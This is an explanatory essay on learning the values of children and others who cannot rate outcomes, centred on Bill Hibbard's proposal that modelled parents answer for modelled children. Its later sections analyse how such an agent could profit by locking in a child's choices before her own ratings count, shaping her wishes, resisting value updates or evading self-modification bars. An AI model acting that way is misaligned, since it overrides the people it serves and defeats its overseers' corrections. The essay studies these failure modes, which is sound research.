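# Learning the values of people who cannot state them: children, guardians and proxy answers

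## The problem: finding out what someone values when they cannot say

Value learning means designing an AI system to find out what people value and act on it, instead of writing the values in by hand. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it formally. So developers collect judgements on particular cases and train the system to generalise from them.

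With today's language models the judgements are mostly comparisons. An annotator (a person who rates outputs) sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a function *r* that gives every response a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often annotators prefer one response to the other. In the most widely used version, the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *y′* is

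1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores predict an even split among annotators, and a one-point lead predicts that about 73% of them will prefer the higher-scoring response. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses with high scores.

Some more ambitious designs would have people, or models of people, rate whole possible futures. Each rating is a utility value, a number between 0 and 1 for how good that future is by someone's standards. The system then acts to bring about futures that people rate highly.

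All of this requires someone who can answer. Newborns and people in the last stages of dementia cannot compare two futures. A seven-year-old will give a number, but she would not understand many of the futures she was rating. In 2014, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that models of parents or guardians should answer for such people. Here, a guardian is a parent or other person entitled to decide or answer for someone else, and a proxy answer is one person's judgement that counts as another's.

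### Competence

Competence is the ability to understand the options in a decision, weigh them and express a judgement. It is specific to the decision more than to the person, so the same girl can be competent to choose between two after-school clubs but not to choose which country to live in.

In English law, a person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Someone who needs pictures or simple language to follow an explanation still counts as understanding it, and someone who can retain the information only briefly may still be able to decide.

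The Act gives almost no powers over children under 16. The best-known test for them comes from the Gillick case, in which a mother unsuccessfully challenged official advice that let doctors give girls under 16 contraception without their parents' consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* entry recounts, Lord Scarman held that the parent's right to decide gives way when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to make up her own mind on the matter. That point is the handover, where the child's own answers replace the guardian's. The entry describes two readings, in which the child's view either takes over all at once when she crosses a threshold or gains weight gradually as she grows more competent. A value-learning system would have to use one of these readings to determine whose answer counts at a given time.

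The entry also makes two points needed for designing a competence test. First, a choice's complexity is separate from its importance. Whether to have a life-saving operation can be a simple choice even though it is momentous, while ordering five courses from a long menu is complicated but hardly matters. Second, the test must not depend on whether the child chooses well, because competent adults sometimes choose badly. A system that accepted a child's rating only when it matched her guardian's would learn nothing from the child.

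### Not yet, once and never competent

Medical ethics usually divides patients who cannot make their own decisions into the formerly competent and the never competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* puts children in the second group. For value learning, it is better to treat children as a third group, because they give different evidence of what they value.

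Adults who lost competence to Alzheimer's disease or a stroke leave the most evidence of their values. It includes decades of choices, things they said to relatives, and sometimes an advance directive, which is an instruction written in case they lost competence. But this evidence may be out of date. The entry describes a woman who prized her intellect and did not want her life prolonged if she developed dementia. She now has dementia, enjoys gardening and music, and no longer wishes to avoid living this way. Collecting more data about her earlier life would not settle whether a system should follow her earlier wishes or her present ones.

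People who have never been competent have never made a considered decision about treatment, but they can still have values. Someone who cannot understand the consequences of a medical treatment may care a great deal about painting, dancing or particular people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that a surrogate can build a quite personal decision from these starting points. Trying to reconstruct the person's own view stops making sense only when even the starting points are missing, as with infants and people with very severe brain damage.

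Children who are not yet competent leave much the same present evidence: what they like, whom they cling to and what makes them cry. Most will also be able to say later whether the adults got it right. This later testimony is useful, but it arrives after the decision and comes from a person whom the decision helped to form, and a child with a terminal illness will never give it. Some decisions can wait until the child is competent. For adults, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires anyone making a decision on a person's behalf to consider whether and when that person is likely to have capacity.

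### Four questions about one choice

In an invented example, the parents of a seven-year-old girl have the chance to move abroad, and an AI system needs her utility value for the future in which they go. The system does not rely on her own number, so it asks her father. It could ask him at least four different questions.

| Question to the father | His answer for moving | His reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
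| What would she say now? | 0.1 | She refuses to leave her grandmother and her best friend. |
| What would she say if she understood? | 0.7 | She thinks she will lose them both by moving. In fact her grandmother plans to follow within the year, and the friend is about to leave town anyway. |
| What is good for her? | 0.4 | She has a speech delay, her therapy has finally begun to work, and a new language would interrupt it. |
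| What do you want for her? | 0.9 | He wants her to grow up near his own family and speak their language. |

Suppose the father rates staying at 0.5 on every question. If the system asks what his daughter would say if she understood the choice, or what he himself wants, it infers that she values moving more than staying. If it asks what she would say now, or what is good for her, it infers the opposite. The father has answered honestly each time. If the system had asked him vaguely how good the move would be "for your daughter", he could have answered any of the four questions without noticing which.

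The answers also differ in who could correct them. Anyone can check what the girl would say now by asking her. A speech therapist may know more than her father about what is good for her. He is the only authority on what he wants for her. What she would say if she understood is the hardest to check, because only she could confirm it and she does not understand yet.

Health researchers often face a version of this problem, because they ask relatives to fill in questionnaires for patients who cannot. *Proxy reporting in health* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions about the carer's own view (how much pain do you think the patient has?) from questions that put the carer in the patient's place (if you were the patient, how much pain would you report?). It cites research in which the wording influenced the answers. Of the 12 studies it reviews, eight asked carers for both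 views and four asked only for the patient's. It is not known whether the carers followed these instructions.

In *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)*, a carer recalled that the older woman she looked after used to say her sheets were fine and did not need a wash. The carer thought they reeked. If asked whether the woman's home is clean enough, the carer could truthfully give either her own view or the woman's. If the survey has space for only one answer, she will give whichever she happens to think of.

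Carers also disagree about which version is more useful. In *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies*, Dagne, Doherty and colleagues (2026) asked 29 carers of people with dementia which perspective they preferred when reporting pain. Eleven preferred the person's perspective, seven preferred their own, and ten thought either would do. Among 55 carers of people with multiple sclerosis, 19 preferred their own perspective and 13 the person's. These were small samples of volunteers from online courses, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they make it doubtful that carers will all default to the same perspective without instructions.

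Law and medical ethics have names for two of the father's four questions. Substituted judgement means deciding as the person would decide if able to, which is close to asking what she would say if she understood. Best interests means deciding by what is good for the person, whatever he or she would choose. On the orthodox view, substituted judgement applies only to people who were once competent, and best interests applies to everyone else, although the court in the Saikewicz case applied substituted judgement to a man who had never been able to decide. In practice the two standards overlap. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* is a best-interests statute, yet it requires the decision-maker to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The decision-maker must also consult carers, where practicable, about what would be best for the person. The test excludes what carers want for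 themselves, or want for the person for reasons of their own.

Asking what a child would want "if she understood" raises a further difficulty. The philosopher John Rawls held that a guardian should choose as the child would choose if she had reached the age of reason and were deciding rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on children's rights finds two readings of this and rejects both. If the chooser is the adult this girl will become, there is no single answer, because the move affects which adult she becomes, and she may grow up to be glad of the decision whether they go abroad or stay at home. If the chooser is the girl herself made suddenly mature, someone has to replace her childish beliefs and desires, and nothing about her determines what the new ones should be.

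This seems right about maturity but too strong about facts. Telling the girl that her grandmother is also coming changes one belief without changing what she cares about, and a parent can often predict the result fairly well. The further the imagined understanding goes beyond such corrections, the more of the answer comes from the person imagining it.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Choosing among the four questions is part of a larger design problem that Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He finds that designers of AI systems that act on a group's combined ethical views must decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them into the single view that guides the system (aggregation).

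Baum argues that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out" for these three decisions, even if the system is cleverer than they are. A process for combining views can consider who should belong to the group, but it will do so by consulting existing members with its existing methods, so somebody has to choose the starting group. His example is the vote for women, which in the United States and elsewhere came about when men voted for it.

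Training a reward model estimates the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a population *A* prefers one response to another. The choice of *A* is easy to overlook. Halpern and colleagues take it as given and study what happens next. Standing is the question of who is in *A*, and it can decide the result. Suppose 45 of 75 adults prefer policy X, while the other 30 adults and all 25 children prefer policy Y. X wins with 60% if *A* includes only the adults, but loses with 45% if it also includes the children.

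Values would be hard to measure even if everyone could talk. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses, which found annual rates from −6% to infinity, partly because the researchers measured them differently. For future generations and non-sentient nature, which nobody can survey or observe, he suggests measurement by proxy, where someone available tries to describe the views that the absent party would have. He does not apply the idea to children, but his two questions about it, who gets a proxy and how to measure the proxy's answer, apply directly to them.

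People who test chatbots for child safety are already answering both questions. For *CAREBench* (2026), a set of test prompts about risks to minors, parents judged 1,021 pairs of prompts and responses. Where the prompt involved a minor using the chatbot, the parents had to consider whether the response was developmentally appropriate and safe for an adolescent. This is the question of what is good for the child, but asked about adolescents in general, whereas the father in the example was answering for one girl he knew. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which presents a similar benchmark, had three adults compare responses for overall child safety: one parent, one expecting parent and one person with no children.

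Aggregation tends to happen without anyone deciding on it. Halpern and colleagues set out a proof that, under idealised conditions, standard reward modelling ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Ranking by Borda score is an old voting rule, and it favours responses that most people find tolerable over those that some love and others reject. With proxy answers, someone must also decide whether the rating the father gives on his daughter's behalf counts as a second full rating alongside his own.

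### Leaving them out

A designer who finds this too difficult might restrict the system to people who can speak for themselves. Everyone else would then have no standing, and would influence what the system does only as far as the people with standing care about them.

Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Excluding so many people is arguably unfair in itself, he says, and could bias a system's values, for instance because young people are generally more accepting of gay and transgender people. But he thinks excluding children may not matter hugely as long as parents have standing, since parents invest so heavily in their children. He worries more about future generations, who have no such advocates. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, similarly says that a system aligned with present people's preferences will look after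 future people if present people care about them, and that this concern is likely to weaken for more distant generations.

Baum's point about parents is reasonable on average, but it doesn't cover everyone. It does nothing for a child whose parents are dead, neglectful or abusive, and little for a woman of sixty who has never been competent and has outlived the relatives who knew her. Even in a loving family, the system receives only the parent's preferences, which give the child's good whatever weight the parent chooses. In the invented family, the system receives 0.9 and no information about the speech therapy.

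Leaving people out also conflicts with the main reason for asking anyone, which is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum calls this the procedural justification. A powerful system's decisions would affect a seven-year-old as much as her father, and probably for longer.

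## Hibbard's proposal: models of parents answer for models of children

Hibbard's proposal that a model of a parent should answer for a model of a child is a small part of a larger design. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book he first put online in 2014, Hibbard (2015) describes an AI system that chooses its actions based on people's ratings of possible futures. He wants ratings because people cannot write down their values as rules. He cites an experiment in which men chose between photos of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photo they had rejected. Many of the men then explained why they had picked that photo.

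Hibbard compares learning human values with machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of human text did better than rules written by linguists. A system could learn values statistically too, but it would need to be a powerful learner, and he wants to avoid having a powerful system that does not yet know what people value. He therefore splits the system into two agents (programs that receive observations and can choose actions). The first learns about the world but never acts in it, and the second acts only once that learning is good enough.

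No computer could evaluate Hibbard's equations exactly, so any real system would have to approximate them. They are still worth following closely because they specify whose answer counts, about what, and when.

### The agent that only learns

Let *h_m* be the record of all actions and observations up to time *m*. The learning agent searches a set *Q* of programs, each of which is a candidate model of the world, and keeps the one that best explains the record:

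q_m = the program q in Q with the highest P(h_m | q) × φ(q)

Here P(h_m | q) is the probability that program *q* would produce the observations in the record, given the actions in it, and φ(q) is the weight of *q* before any evidence, which is greater for shorter programs. The selected program, *q_m*, simulates the world, including each person in it.

A good record has to include actions, but the learning agent must not take any. Hibbard therefore has many separate AI systems act instead. Each talks with one person and with none of the other systems, so none of them learns how society as a whole works. The learning agent watches these conversations, along with people's interactions with each other and with physical objects. Hibbard proves that the agent will report its model accurately, because the record is complete before the agent computes the model and nothing in the report can change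 how well the model fits.

Children are already at a disadvantage here. A two-year-old can hold very little conversation with such a system, so it has to build its model of her mostly by watching her.

### Asking a modelled person

The acting agent uses *q_m*. For each possible action, it works out which futures might follow and how good each one is, then takes the action with the highest expected total value. Later moments count for less, because their value is multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step into the future. Hibbard recommends a γ close to 1, so that long-term consequences keep most of their weight.

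To find out how good a future is, the agent questions the people in its simulation. His equation 7.7 gives the rating from one person:

u_d(z′)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z′) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z′)

- *d* is one person on the list *D* of people whose values count.
- *z′* is one simulated course of events, running up to some moment in the future.
- *h_d(z′)* is what *d* lives through in *z′*.
- *u_d(z′)* stands for *d*'s values as they are at the end of *z′*, so the left-hand side is how good *d* then thinks that life is.
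- *z″* is a continuation of *z′* in which the agent asks the modelled *d* for a rating and gets a reply within a reasonable time.
- *w(z″)* is the reply, a number between 0 and 1.
- *P(z″ | z′)* is the probability that the simulation continues from *z′* in this way.
- Σ means adding up over all such continuations.

This is an average of the possible replies, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the modelled Ana has a 60% chance of replying 0.9, a 30% chance of replying 0.6 and a 10% chance of not replying in time. Her rating is (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.9 = 0.8. Nobody has to understand how the simulation of Ana works, because the agent asks her in ordinary language.

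### Today's person judges the future

Equation 7.7 is unsafe because the agent can change the people who rate it. Each rating comes from the person as she is at the end of *z′*, after the agent has affected her, so an agent could score well by making people easy to please. Hibbard gives the example of an agent that operates on a man's brain, and the man then rewards it whether or not it helps him.

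His solution is to have people judge the future as they are now. Equation 7.9 has the same form:

u_d(z_x)(h_d(z′)) = Σ P(z″ | z_x) w(z″) / Σ P(z″ | z_x)

The new symbol, *z_x*, is a simulated course of events up to time *x*, the moment from which *d* judges. For the acting agent, *x* is the present, *m*. The question-and-answer session *z″* now continues from *z_x* instead of from the future being judged. To do this, the agent runs two copies of the simulation, one at the present and one at the future moment, and connects them. The simulated present-day person explores the sights and sounds of a short stretch at the end of *z′*, then gives a number.

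The agent can no longer raise its score by altering Ana next year, because that does not change what this year's Ana would say. If it shows her a future in which it has tampered with her brain, she can give that future a lower score.

The record up to time *x*, written *h_x*, usually fits several slightly different versions of the present. The agent averages a person's ratings over these versions, weighted by their probability, to get *u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))*.

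### Combining the ratings

Equation 7.11 then takes the average over everyone on the list:

value of z′ = Σ u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′)) / |D|

The sum runs over every person *d* in *D*, and |D| is the number of people. Each person adds between 0 and 1 to the sum, which Hibbard compares to "one person, one vote". He concedes that adding up different people's ratings has no rigorous basis. But a system that could not combine them would have to serve one person, and if the system were powerful, it would make that person a dictator. Someone who has died stays on the list and counts as 0, since otherwise the agent could raise the average by letting dissatisfied people die.

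Hibbard chooses to give everyone equal weight, but he also describes a variant for privately owned systems in which each person's weight might depend on how many shares they own. Children own very few shares, so they would get almost no weight. He warns that unequal weights would create extreme inequality.

A plain average can also sacrifice a few people for the sake of many. He considers maximising the lowest rating instead (equation 7.14), an idea he takes from John Rawls, but an agent that helped only the least contented person would be politically unrealistic, and someone whom nothing could console would leave it with little to work towards. His compromise is equation 7.15:

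value of z′ = Σ f(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z′))) / |D|

The function *f* converts a rating between 0 and 1 into another number between 0 and 1. It always rises, but less and less steeply, which makes it concave. Hibbard does not choose a particular *f*, but f(u) = (3u − u²)/2 would fit. With this function, raising someone's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. He likens the effect to progressive taxation. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) later called the function "a hack" and added that there seem to be no good theoretical answers about how to handle human utility values.

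### Two sentences about children

Just after equation 7.7, Hibbard notes that some people, "such as minor children, are not competent to assign values to histories". He says the models of their parents or guardians can answer for them. He says nothing else about how to rate a child's future.

The term that changes is *w(z″)*, the reply. Every other part of the formula that belonged to the child still does. If *d* is an eight-year-old called Cleo, she keeps her own place in *D* and her own share of the average, 1/|D|. The life under review, *h_d(z′)*, is Cleo's life and not her mother's. Only the number comes from someone else. (The continuation *z″* has to change as well, since it now contains a conversation with the modelled parent.)

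Hibbard states this rule for equation 7.7 and does not repeat it for 7.9, which replaces 7.7 in the finished design. He presumably meant it to carry over, because 7.9 contains the same reply term and someone still has to supply a number for Cleo. But the rule works very differently under 7.9. Under 7.7, people judge as they are at the end of *z′*. If *z′* runs for twenty years, Cleo is then 28 and can answer for herself, so her mother's answers automatically stop mattering. Under 7.9, people judge as they are today. Cleo is eight, so her mother rates every year of Cleo's life, including her old age.

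None of Hibbard's three papers from 2012 contains the rule that models of parents answer for models of children. The closest is *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, which already has the two agents, the question to modelled people, the switch to present-day judges and the concave function. It averages over every human on a list that the designers compile, and does not mention children or guardians. *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* reuses only the learning agent, to build a simulator in which designers can test other AI systems. *Model-based Utility Functions* works out how to define an agent's goals in terms of a world model that the agent has to learn, and involves no human raters. Hibbard seems to have added the children when he expanded this work into the book.

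### Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev

An invented example shows how much can depend on the reply. In future X a town's quarry stays open, and in future Y it closes and becomes a lake. Ana and Ben are Cleo's parents, and Dev is their childless neighbour. For simplicity, the agent adds up plain ratings, as in equation 7.11. Dividing by the number of people would not change which future scores higher.

| | Future X | Future Y | Winner |
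| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's rating | 0.8 | 0.4 | |
| Ben's rating | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Dev's rating | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Total without Cleo | 1.6 | 1.8 | Y |
| Total if Ana's own ratings also count as Cleo's | 2.4 | 2.2 | X |
| Total if Ana reports what she thinks Cleo will later say (0.3 and 0.7) | 1.9 | 2.5 | Y |

Leaving Cleo out gives Y, while including her gives X or Y, depending on how Ana understands the question. Cleo herself is the same in the last two rows. If Ana enters her own ratings, the agent behaves as if there were two Anas, and a household with a child outvotes one without. Proposals to give parents extra votes at elections raise the same issue.

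The concave function does not change any of these results. With the curve above, Y wins by 2.09 to 1.88 without Cleo, X wins by 2.76 to 2.61 with Ana's own ratings, and Y wins by 2.90 to 2.29 with her prediction. If the curve bent much more steeply, Y would win every time because Dev's 0.2 would weigh so heavily. Y would also win every time under the rule of maximising the lowest rating. Copying a parent's rating can never change the outcome under that rule, because repeating a number does not change which number is lowest.

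A wrong proxy answer also misdirects the protection *f* is meant to give. Suppose the agent chooses future X and Cleo would rate her life there at 0.3, but the agent has recorded Ana's answer of 0.8 for her. Raising Cleo's true rating by 0.1 should add 0.115 to the sum. The agent expects a gain of only 0.065, so it puts its effort into someone who seems worse off. Because *f* favours people with low recorded ratings, it helps a miserable child only if her guardian reports that she is miserable.

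### What Hibbard leaves undecided

Hibbard does not say which question the agent should ask the parent. Of the four questions to the father in the earlier example, Hibbard's wording comes closest to asking what is good for the child, since the parent is rating the child's life. But a modelled parent asked "how good is this future for Cleo?" could still answer one of the other three questions instead.

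He does not say who counts as incompetent either. "Minor children" suggests a legal age limit, while "not competent to assign values to histories" suggests a test of ability. The two criteria give different results for a thoughtful sixteen-year-old, and for a man with advanced dementia who has long outlived his parents. Hibbard's design may also require less competence of people, because the agent predicts the consequences and they only have to explore the result and say how good it is. A twelve-year-old who could not foresee what closing a quarry would do to her town might still have a reasonable opinion about the town she is shown.

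Someone would also have to run the test. If the acting agent ran it, the agent could have a reason to keep finding Cleo incompetent as long as Ana was easier to please.

Disagreement between parents can change the outcome in the quarry example. If the agent enters Ana's own ratings for Cleo, X wins. If it enters Ben's instead, Y wins by 2.3 to 2.2, and if it averages the two parents' ratings, X wins by 2.3 to 2.25. The book has no rule for choosing among these options, although the agent would need one whenever separated parents disagree about a school.

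When both parents are dead, the provision for "guardians" helps only if the guardian is a person. The legal guardian of a child in care may be a public authority, and no modelled person in the simulation corresponds to it. A designer would have to choose a social worker, a foster parent or an official to answer for the child, and each might give quite different numbers.

An abusive parent is the worst case, because the rule lets the person the child most needs protection from answer for her in the average. A father who wants control over his daughter may give 0.9 to futures in which she cannot leave him. Other people could rate those futures low out of concern for her, but most do not know she exists. Disqualifying him would require a standard for judging answers that did not come from him, and the scheme has none.

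### The handover problem

Ana's answers are supposed to count only until the handover, when Cleo's own answers replace them. But the agent plans past the handover from the start, and until then it judges the whole plan by Ana's present values.

Suppose the handover comes on Cleo's eighteenth birthday, ten years away, and the agent is planning for the next sixty years. Ana would like Cleo to stay in the town. She rates each year of Cleo's life there at 0.9 and each year elsewhere at 0.4. The adult Cleo would rate each year in the town at 0.3 and each year elsewhere at 0.8. If the agent leaves the choice open, Cleo will spend ten years in the town and, once her own ratings count, fifty years elsewhere. The agent could instead arrange her schooling and savings now so that she can never afford to leave.

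| Plan | Total by Ana's present ratings | Total by the adult Cleo's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the choice open (10 years in town, 50 elsewhere) | 29 | 43 |
| Settle it now (60 years in town) | 54 | 18 |

These totals leave out γ, which makes little difference if γ is close to 1. By the only ratings the agent is using for Cleo, settling the matter now is almost twice as good. The agent has a reason to settle it now *because* Cleo's own values will soon replace her mother's.

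This argument assumes that the agent foresees the handover. The planning equations in Hibbard's chapter 7 assume that the agent will keep using today's ratings, so an agent that followed them literally would see no deadline and no need to hurry. It would still do nothing to keep Cleo's options open, since her later values do not appear in its calculation, and it would take an irreversible step whenever Ana's ratings slightly favoured one. A more capable agent would probably notice that its goals were due to change. Hibbard's worry that agents might resist updates shows that he expects them to make such calculations.

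Adults change their minds too, but their ratings next year will mostly resemble this year's. With a child, the agent can expect a different person to take over the ratings at a roughly predictable time.

The switch to present-day judges also protects children less well than adults. The agent gains nothing by altering Ana, because she judges the result herself and her present answers are already fixed. But it might gain by altering her daughter Cleo, because Ana judges that result too. If Ana would be delighted with a daughter who never wanted to leave, then shaping Cleo's wishes that way raises the rating.

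Many parents would be appalled by a future in which their child could not leave, and would rate it at 0.1 however close to home she lived. If they noticed, their disapproval would remove the agent's reason to settle things early. But a modelled parent explores only a short stretch at the end of *z′*, and a daughter living contentedly in her home town may look much the same whether or not she could have left. In his 2019 article, Hibbard calls it "an interesting question" how present people would value futures in which their values have changed. Every parent faces a version of this question, because every child's values change.

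If the agent asks Ana to predict the ratings Cleo will give as an adult, and she predicts them correctly, the two columns of the table become identical and the agent gains nothing by acting early. The handover problem is therefore only as large as the gap between the guardian's answers and the child's eventual ones. How well people predict their relatives' answers is an empirical question. Coherent extrapolated volition, a rival proposal, would have the AI system make the predictions itself.

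### Relearning values, and agents that resist it

Hibbard opposes freezing anyone's values. In section 7.6 he argues that people will become richer, better educated and more intelligent, that their values will change as a result, and that it would be a catastrophe if AI systems kept running the world by the old ones. Few people today would want to live under the prejudices of past centuries. The agent should therefore update its record, learn a new model and question everyone again, perhaps at every time step. New people could join *D* when its existing members agree that they are human. Relearning matters even more for children than for adults, because it is the only way their own answers are ever included.

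But relearning works against the agent's current goals. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent free to rewrite itself will not choose to change its goals. It scores each possible rewrite by its current goals, and a successor that pursues something else cannot score higher on them. An agent with compulsory updates might therefore try to get rid of them. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hibbard described this as an instance of what Armstrong calls "motivated value selection". An agent serving Ana's ratings can keep Cleo in the town after she turns eighteen either by settling the matter beforehand or by preventing the handover.

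Hibbard's remedy, in section 8.4 of the book, is what he calls a self-modelling agent. It looks back over its past actions and scores each one, instead of planning forward with a fixed set of ratings. An action's score is the discounted total of the ratings that people, as they were just before the action, would give to everything that has happened since. The agent learns to predict these scores and takes the action with the highest predicted score. Because the ratings for later actions come from later versions of people, the pattern the agent learns includes the updating of values, and there is no longer a fixed goal for the updates to conflict with.

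Using later models of people as judges gives the agent a reason to alter people again, so Hibbard adds a check. For each past action, the agent compares people's total rating of the events that followed, using their values after the action, with the total for the same events using their values before it. If the later total is higher, the action may have worked by changing people's values, and the agent enters a score of 0. Hibbard offers three versions. The strictest forbids a higher total at any later time, another forbids a higher total on average, and the third forbids an upward trend.

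Hibbard does not apply any of this to children, and it goes wrong when applied to Cleo. Suppose that her place in the average passes from Ana to her when she turns eighteen, and that everyone else's ratings stay the same. If the agent leaves her choice open, the earlier judge gives the sixty years 29 and the later judge gives them 43. Because the total has risen by 14, the action fails all three versions of the check and scores 0. If the agent settles her choice early, the total falls from 54 to 18, so the action passes and keeps its score of 54. An agent that had watched some children grow up under its care would learn to settle their choices early.

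In a large population, other people's changes could hide or cancel this effect, but the check would still not distinguish a person who has been altered from a place in the average that has passed to someone else. A designer could fix this fault by leaving out of the comparison anyone who has taken over from a guardian. Leaving the choice open would then score 29 again, but settling it early would still score 54, because the people of that time judge an action taken when Cleo was eight, and Ana was then judging for Cleo.

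To change that result, the adult Cleo would have to judge what the agent did in her childhood. But an agent that expects her verdict has a reason to bring her up to be pleased. So the agent has a reason to act before the child can answer if it uses today's judges, and to shape her answer if it uses tomorrow's. Hibbard's remedy deals with an agent that would cancel the handover, but not with one that acts before the handover takes place.

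Hibbard does not claim to have proved that the remedy works, even for adults. In section 8.7, he says that removing the conflict between goals and updates makes the agent less likely to rewrite itself. He would also bar the agent from directly changing its own program, but he admits that indirect routes, such as building another agent to do it, are too subtle to filter out. He then lists eight components of the whole proposal, calls its complexity a weakness, and expects it to contain errors.

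### Trusting people and watching them

The scheme accepts people's ratings without checking them against an outside standard of a good life. Hibbard defends this by comparing it with democracy. Voters must both predict what a policy will do and decide whether they want it, whereas here the agent makes the predictions and people only judge the results. An objective measure of well-being would need rules, which are ambiguous, and perhaps the judgement of other people, who may be corrupt. Using a person's own rating avoids both problems. Each person's rating also has limited power, because someone who gives every future the same number has no influence on the choice between them, and everyone's self-interest balances against everyone else's.

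This defence mostly fails for a child, because her rating is another person's judgement and so is open to the error and corruption that Hibbard wanted to keep out. The balance of self-interest also fails if a parent's interests are counted twice, once as the parent's own and again as the child's.

*Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) contains a better argument for asking parents. Hibbard says that people are good at learning what others value if they are close to them for a long time. He is arguing that very intelligent machines could do the same, but his point supports asking parents at least as strongly. But it shows only that a parent may know what a child values. Whether the parent reports it depends on the question and on the parent's motives.

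Hibbard thinks that people's judgement is sometimes unsafe. In the book he points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery long persisted under America's democratic constitution. In the dialogue with Muehlhauser he says that some groups wish to exterminate or subjugate others, so designers may need "semantic surgery" to filter such wishes out of the values that an AI system acts on. If hostile adults' ratings need a filter, hostile guardians' answers presumably do too, although he does not suggest one.

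Hibbard's design depends on knowing every person well enough to predict how they would rate any conceivable outcome, and he openly calls it "extremely intrusive" and manipulative. In the preface he says that it does not match his own somewhat libertarian political instincts. He accepts it because he expects powerful AI systems to be intrusive in any case, and would rather have one based on everybody's values. He suggests that it would be made acceptable by openness and a kind of contract, in which people consent to be modelled and in return have their values represented.

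People who object could opt out at two levels. They could refuse to talk to the system but let it observe and model them, so that it would still count their values, perhaps less accurately. Or they could refuse to be modelled at all and rely on everyone else's compassion.

A young child cannot agree to such a contract, so her guardian would have to agree for her, and she would spend her childhood under observation because someone else consented. She would also be affected if her guardian refused to be modelled. If Ana opts out for her own privacy, there is no model of Ana to ask about Cleo, and Cleo loses her mother's answers.

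## Inferring a child's values from the child's own behaviour

Hibbard's system uses a model of a parent to answer for the child. A system could instead observe the child and work out which values would explain what she does. Nobody would then answer for her, so no parent could substitute his own wishes for hers. This is difficult because young children often act against their own aims.

In *Less Is More*, a 2005 paper, for example, Carlson and colleagues showed 101 children aged three and four a tray with five treats and a tray with two. The treats on the tray a child pointed at went to a puppet monkey, and the child got the treats on the other tray, so a child who wanted five had to point at the tray with two. All the children said they preferred the larger amount. 90% understood straight away that the monkey would get the treats they pointed at, and the rest understood after a reminder.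 Yet the youngest three-year-olds pointed at the tray with two treats in only 49% of trials, no better than chance. Children of about four and a half did so in 78%.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses this task to argue that values differ from preferences, if a preference is whatever a person's choices reveal. A system that knew the rules and took each choice at face value would conclude that a child who kept pointing at the five treats wanted to get two. The researchers did not record how the children felt about losing, but Sotala presumes they were not particularly happy.

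### Choices with random mistakes

The standard technique for inferring values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. A reward function scores what happens, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and searches for behaviour that earns a high total.

Since people make mistakes, most versions assume that choices are noisy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the usual formula, called Boltzmann rationality:

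P(c) ∝ e^(β E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that the person makes choice *c*, E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models.

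Suppose an invented three-year-old, Nell, points at the five treats in 12 of 16 trials. Each time, she gets two treats. She has picked that outcome three times as often as the alternative, so the formula gives

e^(β (U(two treats) − U(five treats))) = 3

With β = 1, two treats are worth about 1.1 more to her than five. Any other positive β would change the size of the gap, but two treats would still be worth more. A robot that acted on this result would take treats away from her.

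Random mistakes cannot explain Nell's choices, because her mistakes mostly go one way. Random mistakes move choices towards an even split, so a girl who wanted five treats and sometimes slipped would still get five more often than not.

### Adding the mistakes to the model

A better learner would estimate the mistakes along with the values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes one that allows for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation by dividing the utility of something *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* sets how strongly the person discounts the future. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The program tries many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates and noise levels, and gives more weight to those that make the observed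 behaviour likely.

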